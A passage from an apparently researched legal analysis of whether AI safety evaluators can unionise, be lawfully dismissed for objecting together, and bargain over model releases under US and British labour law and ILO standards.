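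In 2006 the AFL-CIO complained to the ILO about *Oakwood* and its two companion rulings (Case No. 2524). In 2008 the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association asked the US government to limit the exclusion to workers who genuinely represent the employer's interests, but the *Oakwood* definitions stayed in place. Human Rights Watch made a related argument under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified.

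Under the Committee's approach, a red-team lead who mainly distributes tests would be hard to classify as a representative of the employer. A release officer might well be one, but could still form an association with other senior safety staff without risking dismissal for it.

### Britain and the Wikimedia dispute

British law has no equivalent list of excluded jobs. When a union and an employer disagree about the bargaining unit, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) decides whether the union's proposed unit is appropriate. The most important consideration is whether the unit is compatible with effective management. The unit does not have to be the best possible one.

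The Central Arbitration Committee's *Bargaining Unit Decision* (2026) concerned the news publisher Politico. The National Union of Journalists (NUJ) wanted a unit of about 34 editorial roles, and Politico wanted to exclude six editors who managed reporters. The panel saw no reason in principle to exclude managers from a unit that includes the people they manage. The editors graded staff and helped recruit them, but people well above the editors decided pay. Politico also argued that the editors knew confidential business plans, but the panel dismissed this as a bare assertion. The NUJ has since secured a recognition agreement.

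Conflicts over pay matter more to the CAC than seniority does. It has excluded deputy managers at the Press Association, who helped to divide a pay budget among their teams, and editors and producers at Business Insider, who had substantial influence over their teams' pay. A unit has to be workable for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and the power to hold back a model creates no obvious conflict in those negotiations. Evaluators, most red-team leads and a committee member with no say over pay could probably all share a unit. An officer with a veto is less likely to be included, mainly because such officers usually rank well above first-line managers. Influence over the business can also matter, as at Business Insider, where the panel took into account that the disputed staff gave feedback that shaped company policy.

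The same issue delayed union recognition for British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In June 2026 the technology workers' union UTAW-CWU sought to represent all of them. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), the union side's account, reports that Safeguard, the company that formally employs the staff, proposed in August to exclude all managers, lawyers and human resources associates because of possible conflicts of interest. The union replied that Safeguard had misunderstood how the foundation sets employment conditions. The CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to rule by 20 November. The reasoning in the Politico case favours including at least the first-line managers. Human resources associates are a harder case if they handle information about pay.

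According to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, the employer side wanted to exclude managers and staff with access to confidential information. At an AI developer, such a broad rule could exclude every evaluator from bargaining, because nobody can test an unreleased model without confidential information. The Politico decision suggests that a developer would have to explain specifically how that information creates a conflict in bargaining.

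Such disputes take time even if the union wins. Wikimedia's American staff applied for an election on 28 July, about a month after the British request, and had voted 158 to 14 for a union by 3 September, according to the National Labor Relations Board's *Wikimedia Foundation, Inc* (2026). In October their British colleagues were still arguing over who was in the unit.

### A unit of safety staff, or of everyone?

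In Britain, a unit of safety staff alone would have a fair chance of approval. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Bargaining Unit Decision* (2025) accepted a unit of about 28 people in one department of Sapphire Technologies, a cybersecurity firm in Glasgow. The unit covered analysts, engineers and their team managers, but not the head of the department. Sapphire objected that the unit would fragment bargaining, and it wanted to exclude several people it planned to move to another part of the company. The panel kept them in because the move was only a plan and they still worked closely with the others. Seventeen days later, the committee's *Recognition Decision* (2025) recognised the union without a ballot.

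A unit also doesn't have to be a large share of the workforce. The consultancy WorkNest describes an application by the GMB union for warehouse staff at one Lidl distribution centre, who made up 1.2 per cent of the supermarket chain's British workforce. The Court of Appeal let that unit stand in 2017. However, both groups each worked at a single site, and evaluators scattered across a developer's product teams would be harder to define as a group.

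In the United States, the Board considers whether workers share a "community of interest", based on factors such as common skills, managers and working conditions. Under *American Steel Construction* (2022), if the union's proposed group is distinct enough, an employer can add other staff only by showing that their interests overlap overwhelmingly with the group's. This rule would help a separate safety department more than evaluators who work alongside product engineers. The Board adopted much the same rule in 2011 and dropped it in 2017, so a union could not count on it to last.

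American law also gives professional employees a vote on whether to share a unit with other workers. The NLRA defines professionals as employees who do mainly intellectual work that requires judgment and knowledge usually gained through long specialised study. Many safety researchers would qualify. Professionals vote on two questions, whether to share a unit with non-professionals and whether to have the union at all. If most reject sharing, the Board counts their votes on the union separately. In *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against the Board for adding nine non-professionals to a unit of 233 professionals at Westinghouse without this vote. But the vote would not let safety staff separate from the engineers who build the models, since many of those engineers are probably professionals too and would outnumber them.

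The exclusions would hurt a small unit most. Suppose a developer has forty safety staff, and the Board decides that six leads are supervisors and four committee members are managers. The union would then lose a quarter of its potential members, including the ones executives listen to. A unit of a thousand technical staff would also lose its leads, but it would still have many experienced people.

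A separate bargaining unit for safety staff has a drawback too, because they would have less leverage on their own. If forty evaluators went on strike, they could hold up a release only as long as the company required their reports, and management could change that policy or hire an outside evaluator. A strike by the engineers who train the models and keep them running would be much harder to work around.

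A wider unit would give safety staff those allies. Wikimedia's American unit had 213 eligible voters, including accountants. Law360's *FCA Employee Unions Win OK To Pursue Recognition* reports that two unions can now seek to negotiate for almost all employees of Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. But in the United States, only the recognised union may bargain for workers in its unit. If it gave up a longer testing period to get a bigger bonus, safety staff could not negotiate their own deal. The union would have to represent them fairly, but courts give unions wide room to compromise, and the Board seldom lets a group break away from an established unit.

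For most developers, the best arrangement is probably a wide bargaining unit in which safety staff have reserved seats on the negotiating committee and a separate vote on any contract term about releases. The union could write both guarantees into its rules. Safety staff should ask for them before the union wins recognition, while the organisers still need their support.

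## Could a developer lawfully dismiss safety engineers for objecting together?

In the United States, the answer depends largely on whose interests the engineers are defending. The NLRA protects employees who act together over their own working conditions, even if they have no union, but it probably does not protect those who act only for the public's sake. British law offers little protection to colleagues who object together without a union, and quite a lot to an individual who reports a danger to the public.

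Suppose six evaluators at an American developer believe a new model needs more testing. A week before the launch, they sign a letter to management asking for a two-week delay, and the company fires all six.

Safety engineers would not need a union to invoke Section 7 of the NLRA, which protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Berger notes in *Miller Plastic Explores Concertedness but Leaves Mutual Aid or Protection* that it applies to union and non-union workplaces alike. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop. The protection also covers letters. The NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity* describes hotel housekeepers who wrote to managers to protest a pay cut of $2 an hour. Their employer fired the workers who had led the effort and signed the letters. After the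 Board's prosecutors took up the case, the fired workers received full back pay and offers of their old jobs.

To decide the evaluators' case, the Board would ask whether the Act covers them, whether they acted together, and whether they did so for mutual aid or protection. It would then ask whether they had forfeited the Act's protection, and whether the company fired them because of the letter.

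### Coverage and acting together

The Act protects only employees, so any of the six whom the Board classed as supervisors would have no protection for signing. The Act must also cover their employer, and it may not cover xAI, a large AI developer that SpaceX has bought. SpaceX fired several engineers in 2022 after an open letter criticising its chief executive, Elon Musk. According to Fox Business' *NLRB dismisses SpaceX case over fired engineers, signals no future enforcement action*, a regional director of the NLRB dismissed their case in 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, after the National Mediation Board took the view that SpaceX came under its authority. That agency administers the labour law for railways and airlines, which protects union organising but does not protect workers acting together as broadly as the Act does. It is unclear which law now covers xAI's safety staff.

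A letter with six signatures is plainly concerted, but a complaint from one person is harder to classify. Under the definition the Board adopted in *Meyers Industries* (1984) and reaffirmed two years later, employees act in concert if they act with other employees or on their authority, and not solely for themselves. A lone employee also qualifies by trying to start group action or by bringing management a complaint that the group shares. From 1975 until *Meyers*, the Board also treated a lone safety complaint as concerted if a safety statute backed it and no colleague disowned it. An evaluator's complaint no longer counts as concerted merely because its subject matters to the other employees.

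In *Miller Plastic Products Inc v. NLRB*, McKee (2025), writing for a federal appeals court, applied the *Meyers* definition to the case of Ronald Vincer, who worked at a plastics factory in Pennsylvania. At a staff meeting in March 2020, Vincer complained that the factory lacked proper precautions against Covid-19 and that people should not be working. A week later he asked the chief operating officer about the rules for returning to work after exposure to the virus, and whether the factory should be open. The company fired him the next day. Nobody had authorised Vincer to speak for them, and a colleague testified that most of what he said reflected his personal concerns. But several others at the meeting had also doubted that the factory should stay open, and the court held that this was enough to make his complaint a group one. It added that an employee need not coordinate with colleagues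 beforehand or succeed in getting them to act.

The Board's 2023 decision in that case overruled *Alstate Maintenance* (2019), which listed five factors for judging a complaint made in front of colleagues, and replaced those factors with a review of all the circumstances. That decision may not last. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, the Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey (2026), wrote in August 2026 that she intended to ask the Board to revisit it. Republicans have held a 3–1 majority on the Board since that month, according to Parsons Behle's *A New NLRB Majority and a Long List of Precedents* (2026). The law firm Jackson Lewis (2026) notes that existing precedents control until the Board changes them, and this one still appears to stand in December 2026. A reversal would hurt lone objectors but make little difference to six people who sign the same letter,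 because they would satisfy any version of the test.

### Objections made for the public's sake

The evaluators' main difficulty is the phrase "mutual aid or protection". In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court read it fairly broadly. It protected paper company workers who wanted to hand out a newsletter opposing a state law on union membership and criticising a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage, although their employer controlled neither matter. The Court said that employees may seek to improve their lot through channels outside the company, but that at some point the link to their interests as employees becomes too weak for the activity to be protected.

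The NLRB's *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004) shows how soon that point can come. In early July 2002, part of a nursing home near Buffalo, New York, was dangerously hot. Four patients went to hospital in four days, and others were listless and pulling off their clothes. Kathleen Reed, a nursing assistant, and Carol Gunnersen, a nurse, called the state's Patient Care Hotline, with Reed pretending to be a patient's relative. The home fired Reed and suspended Gunnersen.

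The Board agreed that the two women had acted together, but held by three votes to two that the NLRA did not protect them. They had called a hotline for patients, and both testified that they had not called about their own working conditions. The majority commended them but ruled against them because "the Act protects employees' interests as employees". It did so even though Reed had felt ill in the heat herself, had failed to get permission to go home, and had told the hotline that there was no water for staff.

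State law required the nursing home's staff to report mistreatment of patients, and the home had posted a notice saying so. The dissenting members argued that the notice made reporting part of the job. Safety staff might make the same argument about OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, which asks them to escalate unresolved concerns about AI safety. But the 2004 majority was not persuaded even by a legal duty to report, so a company policy probably wouldn't be enough.

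One member of the majority, Ronald Meisburg, wrote separately that patients' well-being was in effect the "product" of a nursing home. He reasoned that the nature of the goods a factory makes is not a condition of its workers' employment, even if they care about it. His argument fits an AI developer even better than a nursing home, because the model is literally the developer's product.

Other cases show how workers can connect a danger to the public with their own jobs. A head nurse at Misericordia Hospital in New York helped write a critical report on staffing and the number of patients per nurse for the body that accredited hospitals. The Board protected her, and a federal appeals court upheld its ruling in 1980 in an opinion that also addressed the hospital's attempts to equate protected activity with disloyalty. In *Parr Lance Ambulance Service* (1982), an ambulance driver and a medical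 technician refused to take out an ambulance that lacked required equipment. The Board ruled in their favour, and the appeals court that upheld the ruling said that even if health workers speak only of patients, "the employee is protected if the situation relates to a working condition".

In *Five Star Transportation* (2007), school bus drivers in Massachusetts wrote to a school committee to oppose a new contractor, which then refused to hire them. The Board protected the drivers who wrote about their own pay and conditions, but not those who wrote only about the children's safety.

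Evaluators have a good argument that they resemble the ambulance crew, because too little time stops them from properly testing whether a model is dangerous, much as missing equipment stopped the crew from doing its job. The *Orchard Park* majority itself said that the Act might have protected staff who complained that thirst left them unable to care for patients. Evaluators who write "we cannot complete the tests you assigned us by Friday" therefore have a fair chance of protection. They would probably not be protected if they wrote only that the model might help someone build a biological weapon, even if they asked for the same two weeks. They might be safer objecting that the model would automate their own jobs, because that objection concerns their own employment.

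Rewording the letter may not be enough. The *Orchard Park* majority gave weight to the women's sworn testimony about their reasons, and an honest evaluator might testify to worrying far more about the public than about overtime. The dissenters answered that the purpose of an action matters more than the motives of the people taking it. The majority partly agreed, saying such testimony would not necessarily defeat a case if the objective facts pointed to working conditions. Evaluators would therefore want records of missed deadlines, cancelled tests and weekend work from before the dispute.

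Meisburg defended the rule by arguing that the NLRA is not a general whistleblower law and that New York already had one. Without the rule, the Board would have to protect almost any joint complaint about any employer's goods. The dissenters cited the law professor Cynthia Estlund, who argues that people care about the quality and effects of their work, so joining together over those effects is itself mutual aid. She adds that many professionals have ethical duties beyond loyalty to an employer. Her argument is especially convincing for safety staff, whom developers hire to worry about the public. But the Board has never adopted it, and the current majority is unlikely to do so.

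*Orchard Park* still appears to be good law. The 2023 *Miller Plastic* decision did not change this because, as Berger explains, it left *Alstate*'s analysis of mutual aid in place. In *Alstate*, an airport porter complained about a customer's poor tip, and the Board held that tips were a matter between porters and customers. In another 2023 case, *American Federation for Children*, the Board did extend mutual aid to employees who supported a job applicant, reasoning that workers who help others may receive help in return. Carey's list of precedents to challenge does not include that decision. It might protect evaluators who spoke up for badly treated outside contractors, but it does not cover speaking up for the general public.

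### Disloyalty and disclosure

Employees with a legitimate complaint can lose the Act's protection because of how they press it. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), television station technicians in a contract dispute handed out leaflets that called the station's programmes second-rate but did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty.

Workers who publicly criticize their employer's product can lose protection even if they mention the labor dispute. Workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise in Minneapolis wanted paid sick leave and put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick staff. The franchise fired six of them. The Board ruled for the workers, but in *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017) a federal appeals court ruled that this attack on the product's safety was disloyal enough to lose protection. An evaluator who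 publicly calls a model unsafe runs much the same risk. Complaining to management instead avoids that risk, because an internal letter doesn't drive away customers.

The NLRA generally lets employees discuss their pay and conditions with outsiders, but it does not let them publish trade secrets. Unreleased test results would often qualify as confidential business information, and instructions for defeating a safeguard almost certainly would. The evaluators could tell a journalist that they had worked three weekends in a row, but they could not safely hand over their test results.

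### The reason for the dismissal

A company rarely admits to firing people for a protected letter. Under the test from *Wright Line* (1980), the Board's lawyers must show that the protected activity was a motivating factor in the dismissal. The employer can still win by proving it would have dismissed the person anyway.

Vincer's case shows how uncertain this can be. The factory said it had fired him for talking too much, using his phone and hurting profits. The court found enough evidence of a forbidden motive in the timing and in the lack of prior formal discipline or an investigation. Three written warnings in his file were unsigned, and the judge who first heard the case gave them no weight. But Vincer had received several spoken warnings, and the factory was cutting jobs that month. In June 2025, more than five years after the dismissal, the court concluded that the Board had not dealt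 properly with this evidence and sent that part of the case back.

If a developer fired all six evaluators and nobody else the morning after their letter, it would struggle to give a credible reason other than the letter. It could do so more easily if it waited four months, gave two of them poor ratings for slow work, and included them in a reorganisation.

How engineers behave while objecting can matter as well. Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026) reports that on 23 September the Board dropped its more worker-friendly 2023 rule on misconduct during protected activity. Under the standard it returned to, a developer may punish an evaluator who insults a manager while discussing the letter, if it would have punished the same insult in any other meeting. Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions* notes that the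 ruling rested on procedural grounds, which leaves the Board's view of the issue somewhat uncertain.

### Google and Project Nimbus

The best-known recent dismissals of technology workers over their employer's product took place at Google. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide AI technology to the Israeli government. Google then dismissed dozens of people, about fifty by the protesters' count, saying they had disrupted colleagues' work. The protesters filed a charge with the NLRB in which, Claims Journal reported, they argued that Google had punished a peaceful protest "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work" and had fired some people merely for seeming to take part.

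The Board does not appear to have ruled on the charge, so it doesn't settle whether the law protects protests over products. Under the test, the protesters would have had to show that the use of Google's technology in Gaza was a matter of their own working conditions. A sit-in can also lose protection if it blocks other people's work or continues after the employer has given its staff a fair chance to be heard. The six evaluators avoid that risk by writing a letter. They also have a stronger case that their complaint is about working conditions, because they object to how long they have for their own tasks.

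An earlier dispute at Google came closer to answering this question but ended in settlements. The NLRB had accused the company of firing five employees for exercising their legal rights, according to Fortune's *Google settles employee fired over activism* (2021). One of the five, the engineer Laurence Berland, settled privately in 2021. The wider case grew out of possible sales of Google's cloud technology to US immigration authorities, and it went through weeks of hearings before a judge. Reuters' *Google settles over firing of workers protesting immigration cloud deal* (2022) reports that the hearings stopped over whether the Board could make Google's legal chief testify, and that six current and former employees then settled. The article adds that the terms stayed secret, that the Board did not object, and that the workers' lawyer said the fight had exhausted her clients.

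Google denied wrongdoing, and no judge decided whether employees may protest together about a customer. The settlement at least shows that workers can cause a large company considerable trouble. But Kathryn Spiers, one of the dismissed engineers, said, "There is no real recourse" (OnLabor, *Today's News & Commentary*, 2022). Even workers who win completely mostly get back pay and an offer of their old job, and Oswalt notes in *Disorganized Labor (Law)* that most turn the offer down.

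### Four changes to the evaluators' letter

Dismissing the engineers over the original letter, which asks for two more weeks without saying why, could be lawful or unlawful. Small changes to the letter would make the outcome easier to predict.

If one evaluator signs alone, the case depends on what the others have said. The evaluator is in roughly Vincer's position if they write after a meeting where several colleagues complained about the deadline, but not if they reached their conclusion privately. In May 2026 the Board upheld a decision against a worker at GE Appliances who had resisted compulsory overtime on her own, as Bloomberg Law (2026) reported. An NLRB legal memo contains a similar conclusion about a hospital nurse who wrote a letter about shared isolation gowns during the pandemic. The nurse had discussed the gowns with a colleague, but not to start group action, and the letter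 dealt only with the nurse's own disgust and fears for their family.

A union contract could protect an engineer who objects alone. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), a truck driver refused on his own to drive a vehicle that he thought unsafe. His union's contract gave drivers that right, and the Supreme Court held that invoking it was a concerted act because the employees had won the right together. If a contract guaranteed fourteen days of testing, a single evaluator who honestly and reasonably insisted on all fourteen would also be engaged in a concerted act, even if no colleague joined the objection.

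The six have their best case if they all cite their own workload. They should describe real problems, such as unfinished tests, lost weekends or pressure to approve work they haven't done. They may also mention the public, as the Misericordia nurses mentioned their patients. The company could still refuse the delay, since the Act protects the request but does not require management to grant it.

Engineers dismissed for posting test results publicly would probably lose a legal challenge. The results are likely to be confidential, and publishing them just before a launch looks like an attack on the product. Adding a complaint about working conditions, such as overtime, would not solve either problem. Separate whistleblower laws, some of which now deal specifically with AI, may protect a report to a government agency.

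Engineers who refuse to hand over an evaluation also risk lawful dismissal. The Act protects a full strike, and the NLRB repeated in *Bethany Medical Center*, a case about hospital laboratory staff who had refused scheduled procedures, that employees may strike without prior notice. The Act does not generally protect employees who stay at work and collect their pay while refusing a task they dislike. Withholding a finished report is riskier still, because the report belongs to the company. The six would be safer if they all stopped work over their testing conditions, though the company could then hire permanent replacements. A strike purely for the public's benefit would face the same *Orchard Park* problem as the letter.

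### The same letter in London

Britain has no equivalent of section 7. It protects employees who act through an independent union, but not colleagues who act on their own and happen to be union members. In *Chant v Aquaboats* (1978), a union member at a boatbuilder organised a petition about unsafe machinery. The union's local office had looked over the text, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal still held that the petition was not a union activity. Six evaluators at Google DeepMind would therefore be better protected if a union representative sent their letter.

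Other British protections depend on the danger itself. The Employment Rights Act 2025, which became law on 18 December 2025, changed some of them in stages.

| Protection | What it covers | Change under the 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Union activity | Acting through an independent union, outside working hours or with the employer's consent | No change to the basic rule |
| Industrial action | Strikes and other action after a valid ballot and notice | Since 18 February 2026, protection from dismissal no longer ends after twelve weeks. The government scheduled protection from lesser punishments for October 2026 |
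| Health and safety | Safety representatives doing their job, and employees who act against serious and imminent danger | No change to the basic rule |
| Whistleblowing | Reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger in the public interest | Since 6 April 2026, the list expressly includes sexual harassment. It has no separate entry for AI |
| Ordinary unfair dismissal | Dismissal without a fair reason or a fair process | From 1 January 2027, employees need six months' service instead of two years |

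Safety representatives have strong protection, but their job concerns hazards at work, so the role would not by itself cover objections to a model's effects on customers. The rule on imminent danger is more promising. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken that he considered unfit to eat. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the law's reference to protecting "other persons" included the public. An evaluator who refused to help release a dangerous model could cite the case, but would still need a reasonable belief that the danger was serious and imminent. That is easier to show for a model already breaking into outside computers than for one that might help a terrorist next year.

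In Britain, whistleblowing law suits the evaluators best. It protects workers who report information if they reasonably believe both that it tends to show someone's health or safety "is likely to be endangered" and that reporting it is in the public interest. The danger need not involve any breach of the law. Protection starts on the first day of the job, applies equally to a lone worker and a group, and requires only a report to the employer. The evaluators should stress their own workload in the United States, but in Britain a letter solely about six people's workload might fail for lack of a public interest.

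To qualify, the letter must convey facts, so a list of failed tests could be enough but a bare request for two more weeks would not. The Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not in *Kraus v Penson*, a 2003 case about breaches of legal duties. An evaluator who thinks a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe may have an excellent reason to speak up without meeting that standard. Reporting a smaller harm that will probably happen would be safer. Staff who post the results publicly must meet further conditions, including that publication was reasonable in the circumstances.

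British employers can also argue that they dismissed someone for how that person raised a concern. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the bank's head of financial audit had reported a fault in a legal agreement and then questioned a senior lawyer's professional awareness. The Court of Appeal accepted that the bank had dismissed her for that personal criticism and not for the report. Employers could make the same argument against safety evaluators, whose work often involves telling colleagues that they have missed something.

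Kong did win a claim for ordinary unfair dismissal. From January 2027, employees with much shorter service will be able to bring that claim, and the employer must show that it had a fair reason and acted reasonably. An evaluator who withheld a report might still lose, since disobeying a reasonable instruction can be a fair reason for dismissal. If all six withheld it without a union ballot, the developer could treat this as unofficial industrial action, and they would then lose the right to claim ordinary unfair dismissal.

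## Can a release decision be put on the bargaining table?

A union may ask for a say over releases and the developer may agree, but under current precedents neither American nor British law obliges the developer to discuss the release decision itself. American law probably does oblige it to discuss much of the work that goes into a release, such as each evaluator's weekly testing load. So a good deal depends on how the union words its demands.

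### What an American employer has to discuss

The NLRA requires an employer and a recognised union to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which are called mandatory subjects. Either side may also raise any other lawful matter, called a permissive subject, but the other side may decline to discuss it. A few terms are illegal even if both sides want them, such as a promise to hire only people who already belong to the union.

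The line between mandatory and permissive subjects comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Wooster Division of Borg-Warner Corp* (1958). The company, an Ohio manufacturer, refused to sign any contract without two clauses. One required the workers to vote secretly on the company's last offer before they could strike. The other named only the union's local branch, not the national union that had won certification. The workers struck for about six weeks and then gave in. The Court held that both clauses were lawful and that the company could propose them. But neither clause dealt with conditions of employment, so the company could not refuse to sign a contract without them.

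The same rule binds unions. A safety union could propose a veto over releases and argue for it, but could not hold out for it until talks reached a genuine impasse. Justice Harlan, who dissented in part, could not see how anyone could bargain over a point without being free to insist on it. He also feared that negotiators would hold back in case a forceful argument counted as unlawful insistence. This is a real problem for a union whose members care more about releases than pay.

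If the developer accepted a release clause, the union could enforce it, but the clause would be less secure than one on pay. Under a 1971 Supreme Court ruling, an employer that breaks a permissive clause during the contract does not commit an unfair labor practice, so the union would have to go to an arbitrator or sue for breach of contract. Once the contract expired, the developer could drop the clause, but it would generally have to keep pay and hours unchanged until the two sides reached a new agreement or an impasse.

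### Two Supreme Court cases and a model launch

In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board et al* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a company should have bargained with its union before replacing its maintenance workers with an outside contractor. Four days before the workers' contract expired, the company had told the union that it would hire a contractor, so a new contract would be "pointless". It expected to save about $225,000 a year, largely by cutting benefits and enforcing stricter work quotas. The Court reasoned that the same work would continue in the same plant, the company was making no capital investment, and its motive was to cut labour costs, which unions and employers regularly negotiate over. The Court also upheld an order to reinstate the workers with back pay.

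Justice Stewart agreed with the result but worried about where the reasoning might lead. In a concurrence that two other justices joined, he wrote that employers need not bargain over decisions that "lie at the core of entrepreneurial control", even if those decisions cost people their jobs. His examples included investing in labour-saving machinery and closing a business. He thought it hardly conceivable that an employer would have to negotiate over product design, and he listed "what shall be produced" among the larger questions that the ruling did not address.

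The U.S. Supreme Court moved toward Stewart's view in *First National Maintenance* (1981). The case involved a company that cleaned nursing homes. One home in Brooklyn had halved the company's weekly fee to $250, and the company decided to leave. About 35 workers had recently voted for a union. The company gave them three days' notice and refused the union's request for a delay to talk. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over its decision to leave.

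The Court distinguished decisions by how directly they affect the employment relationship. Work rules and the order of layoffs are almost entirely about that relationship, so the employer must bargain over them. Advertising, financing and "product type and design" affect it only indirectly, so the employer need not bargain over them. Closing part of a business is harder to classify because it eliminates jobs for reasons that have nothing to do with the workers. For decisions that substantially affect whether jobs continue, the Court requires bargaining only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business.

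A model launch looks most like a decision about product type and design. Safety staff might argue that the balancing test should apply anyway, but they would probably lose under it. The Court counted an employer's need for speed and secrecy against mandatory bargaining, and developers that compete to release models first would claim both needs. The Court also worried that a union could use bargaining to delay a decision, and a delay is often what safety staff would be asking for.

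Neither case was about launching a product, so the justices' remarks about products were not strictly necessary to their rulings. The NLRB could in theory depart from those remarks, but there is little reason to expect it to, especially under the current majority.

A developer may have to bargain when it releases a model internally to do its evaluators' work. This resembles *Fibreboard* because the same testing would continue in the same company at a lower labour cost. Kyriakoudes makes this argument for writers and actors in *Securing Workers’ Futures*, treating their replacement by AI as a form of subcontracting over which employers must bargain. The developer would answer that it was investing in new technology, which Stewart placed at the core of entrepreneurial control. The 1981 ruling expressly left the question of automation open, so the union would at least have an arguable case.

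### Bargaining over the effects of a launch

Even when an employer may make a decision alone, it must bargain over the decision's effects on its workers, which is called effects bargaining. The cleaning company accepted this duty and reached an agreement with the union on severance pay. According to the Court, such bargaining must take place "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time", which normally means before the employer acts.

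Safety staff may have to work weekends before a launch and be on call afterwards in case the model causes problems. Some may also have to read disturbing material that users produce with it. A union could use effects bargaining to negotiate overtime pay, rotas, extra staff, counselling and time off, but not to change the launch date or the safeguards. A routine release that left everyone's work unchanged would not trigger the duty to bargain.

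Advance notice may be the most useful part of effects bargaining for safety staff. An employer must give the union the information it needs to understand the subject under negotiation, so a developer that has to discuss the on-call rota for a new model must disclose that the model is coming. The developer could still ask for confidentiality. The Court thought that effects bargaining could also indirectly ensure "that the decision itself is deliberately considered". For example, a manager who has to explain, a month ahead, how six people will monitor a model may well realize that the team is too small.

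But the remedy is weak. When an employer closes a site without bargaining over the effects, the Board usually orders it to bargain and to pay the dismissed workers for a limited period. If a model release leads to no dismissals, the employer may owe little. An order to bargain would also probably come long after the model was released.

### Britain and the ILO

The British list of compulsory subjects is shorter. Under the *Employment Relations Act 1999*, an employer that the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) has ordered to recognise a union must negotiate over "pay, hours and holidays", unless the two sides agree on other matters before or after the order. A developer that recognises a union voluntarily can agree to negotiate over anything, including releases, but nothing compels it to. Google has relied on the three core topics in its dispute with DeepMind's London staff.

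The government's guide *Statutory Recognition*, which covers applications from 30 October 2026, says the CAC can specify a bargaining procedure if the two sides can't agree on one. That procedure is legally enforceable unless the two sides decide otherwise. It sets out how they meet and exchange offers, but it does not add to the list of subjects for bargaining.

Recognition also brings rights to information and consultation. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, explains that a recognised union can ask the CAC to order disclosure of information for collective bargaining. The employer must also inform the union, and consult it where appropriate, about collective redundancies and, if the union requests it, about health and safety and training. Consultation on training could be useful if evaluators lack the skills to test a model for biological risks. Health and safety again covers only hazards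 at work.

Article 4 of Convention No. 98 does not limit the terms and conditions of employment to three topics. The ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association has repeatedly objected when governments unilaterally narrow what can be negotiated, though it accepts that some matters belong mainly to management. In cases about teachers, the Committee considers the broad lines of educational policy unsuitable for collective bargaining, although the authorities may normally consult teachers' unions about them. But teachers must be free to bargain over how those policies affect their conditions of employment.

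The same approach would leave a developer's release decision with management, recommend that management consult safety staff about it, and let those staff bargain over workloads and staffing. This resembles the American distinction between decisions and their effects. It would give staff more than the British core topics do, though a union could not enforce it against the developer.

### The parts of a release that are working conditions

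The best argument for bargaining over releases is that a release decision involves several earlier decisions, including how many people will test the model, for how long, to what standard, and whose names will go on the report. Stewart himself listed the amount of work expected, rest periods and safety practices among the things that "would all seem conditions of one's employment". If a union can negotiate enough of these matters, it may influence the release without bargaining over the release itself. This works better for some matters than for others.

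A limit on how much testing an evaluator must complete in a week is very likely a mandatory subject of bargaining. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer may not unilaterally change such terms while they are being negotiated. A developer that had always allowed ten days for a set of tests could therefore face an unfair labor practice charge if it demanded the same tests in three days during negotiations. But it could cut the number of tests to match the shorter deadline, which would leave the evaluators' workload unchanged, and plausibly call the amount of testing a product decision. A workload clause is therefore better at preventing overwork than at keeping a poorly tested model from reaching the public.

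Safety staff could ask for a minimum number of qualified testers on each major evaluation. Nurses have won similar terms on understaffing, which harms both workers and the public. In January 2023, about 7,000 nurses at the Mount Sinai and Montefiore hospitals in New York struck for three days and won staffing levels that an arbitrator could enforce with financial awards. A few months later, an arbitrator ordered Mount Sinai to pay nurses in its newborn intensive care unit more than $127,000 for working short-staffed. The award made understaffing more expensive but did not close the unit. Safety staff have a slightly weaker case than nurses, because a developer with too few testers can test less, whereas a nurse with too many patients can't avoid the extra work.

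*The right to refuse assignments.* The work employees must do is plainly a condition of employment. The 2023 Hollywood writers' contract set a useful precedent by barring studios from requiring writers to use AI software, though a writer may choose to use it with the company's consent. Evaluators could seek a similar right to decline, without penalty, a test they cannot do properly in the time allowed. The developer could still give the test to someone else.

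Some union contracts address professional standards. Many nurses' contracts create a professional practice committee, where nurses discuss patient care with management. Nurses in several American unions also use a form to accept an unsafe assignment under protest. The form records their objection and who knew about the problem. Newspaper contracts often let reporters keep their names off an article they object to, though the paper may still publish it. The equivalent for an evaluator would be a right not to sign a safety report that leaves out failed tests.

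The law is less favourable to a union that wants to bargain over the standards themselves. In *Peerless Publications* (1987), a case about a newspaper's ethics code, the NLRB accepted that a publisher can sometimes impose narrowly drawn rules without bargaining if they protect the paper's credibility, because readers' trust is central to the product. A developer could argue the same about its rules for deciding whether a model is safe. The union would have a stronger claim to bargain over how the company applies those rules to union members, such as whether it can discipline an evaluator who follows them.

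Evaluators may worry about being sued or blamed if a report turns out to be wrong. A promise by the developer to pay legal costs for work done in good faith is a job benefit, so the developer would probably have to discuss it. Such a clause might make evaluators more willing to put bad news in writing, but it would not directly affect the launch.

### What unions have already won over AI

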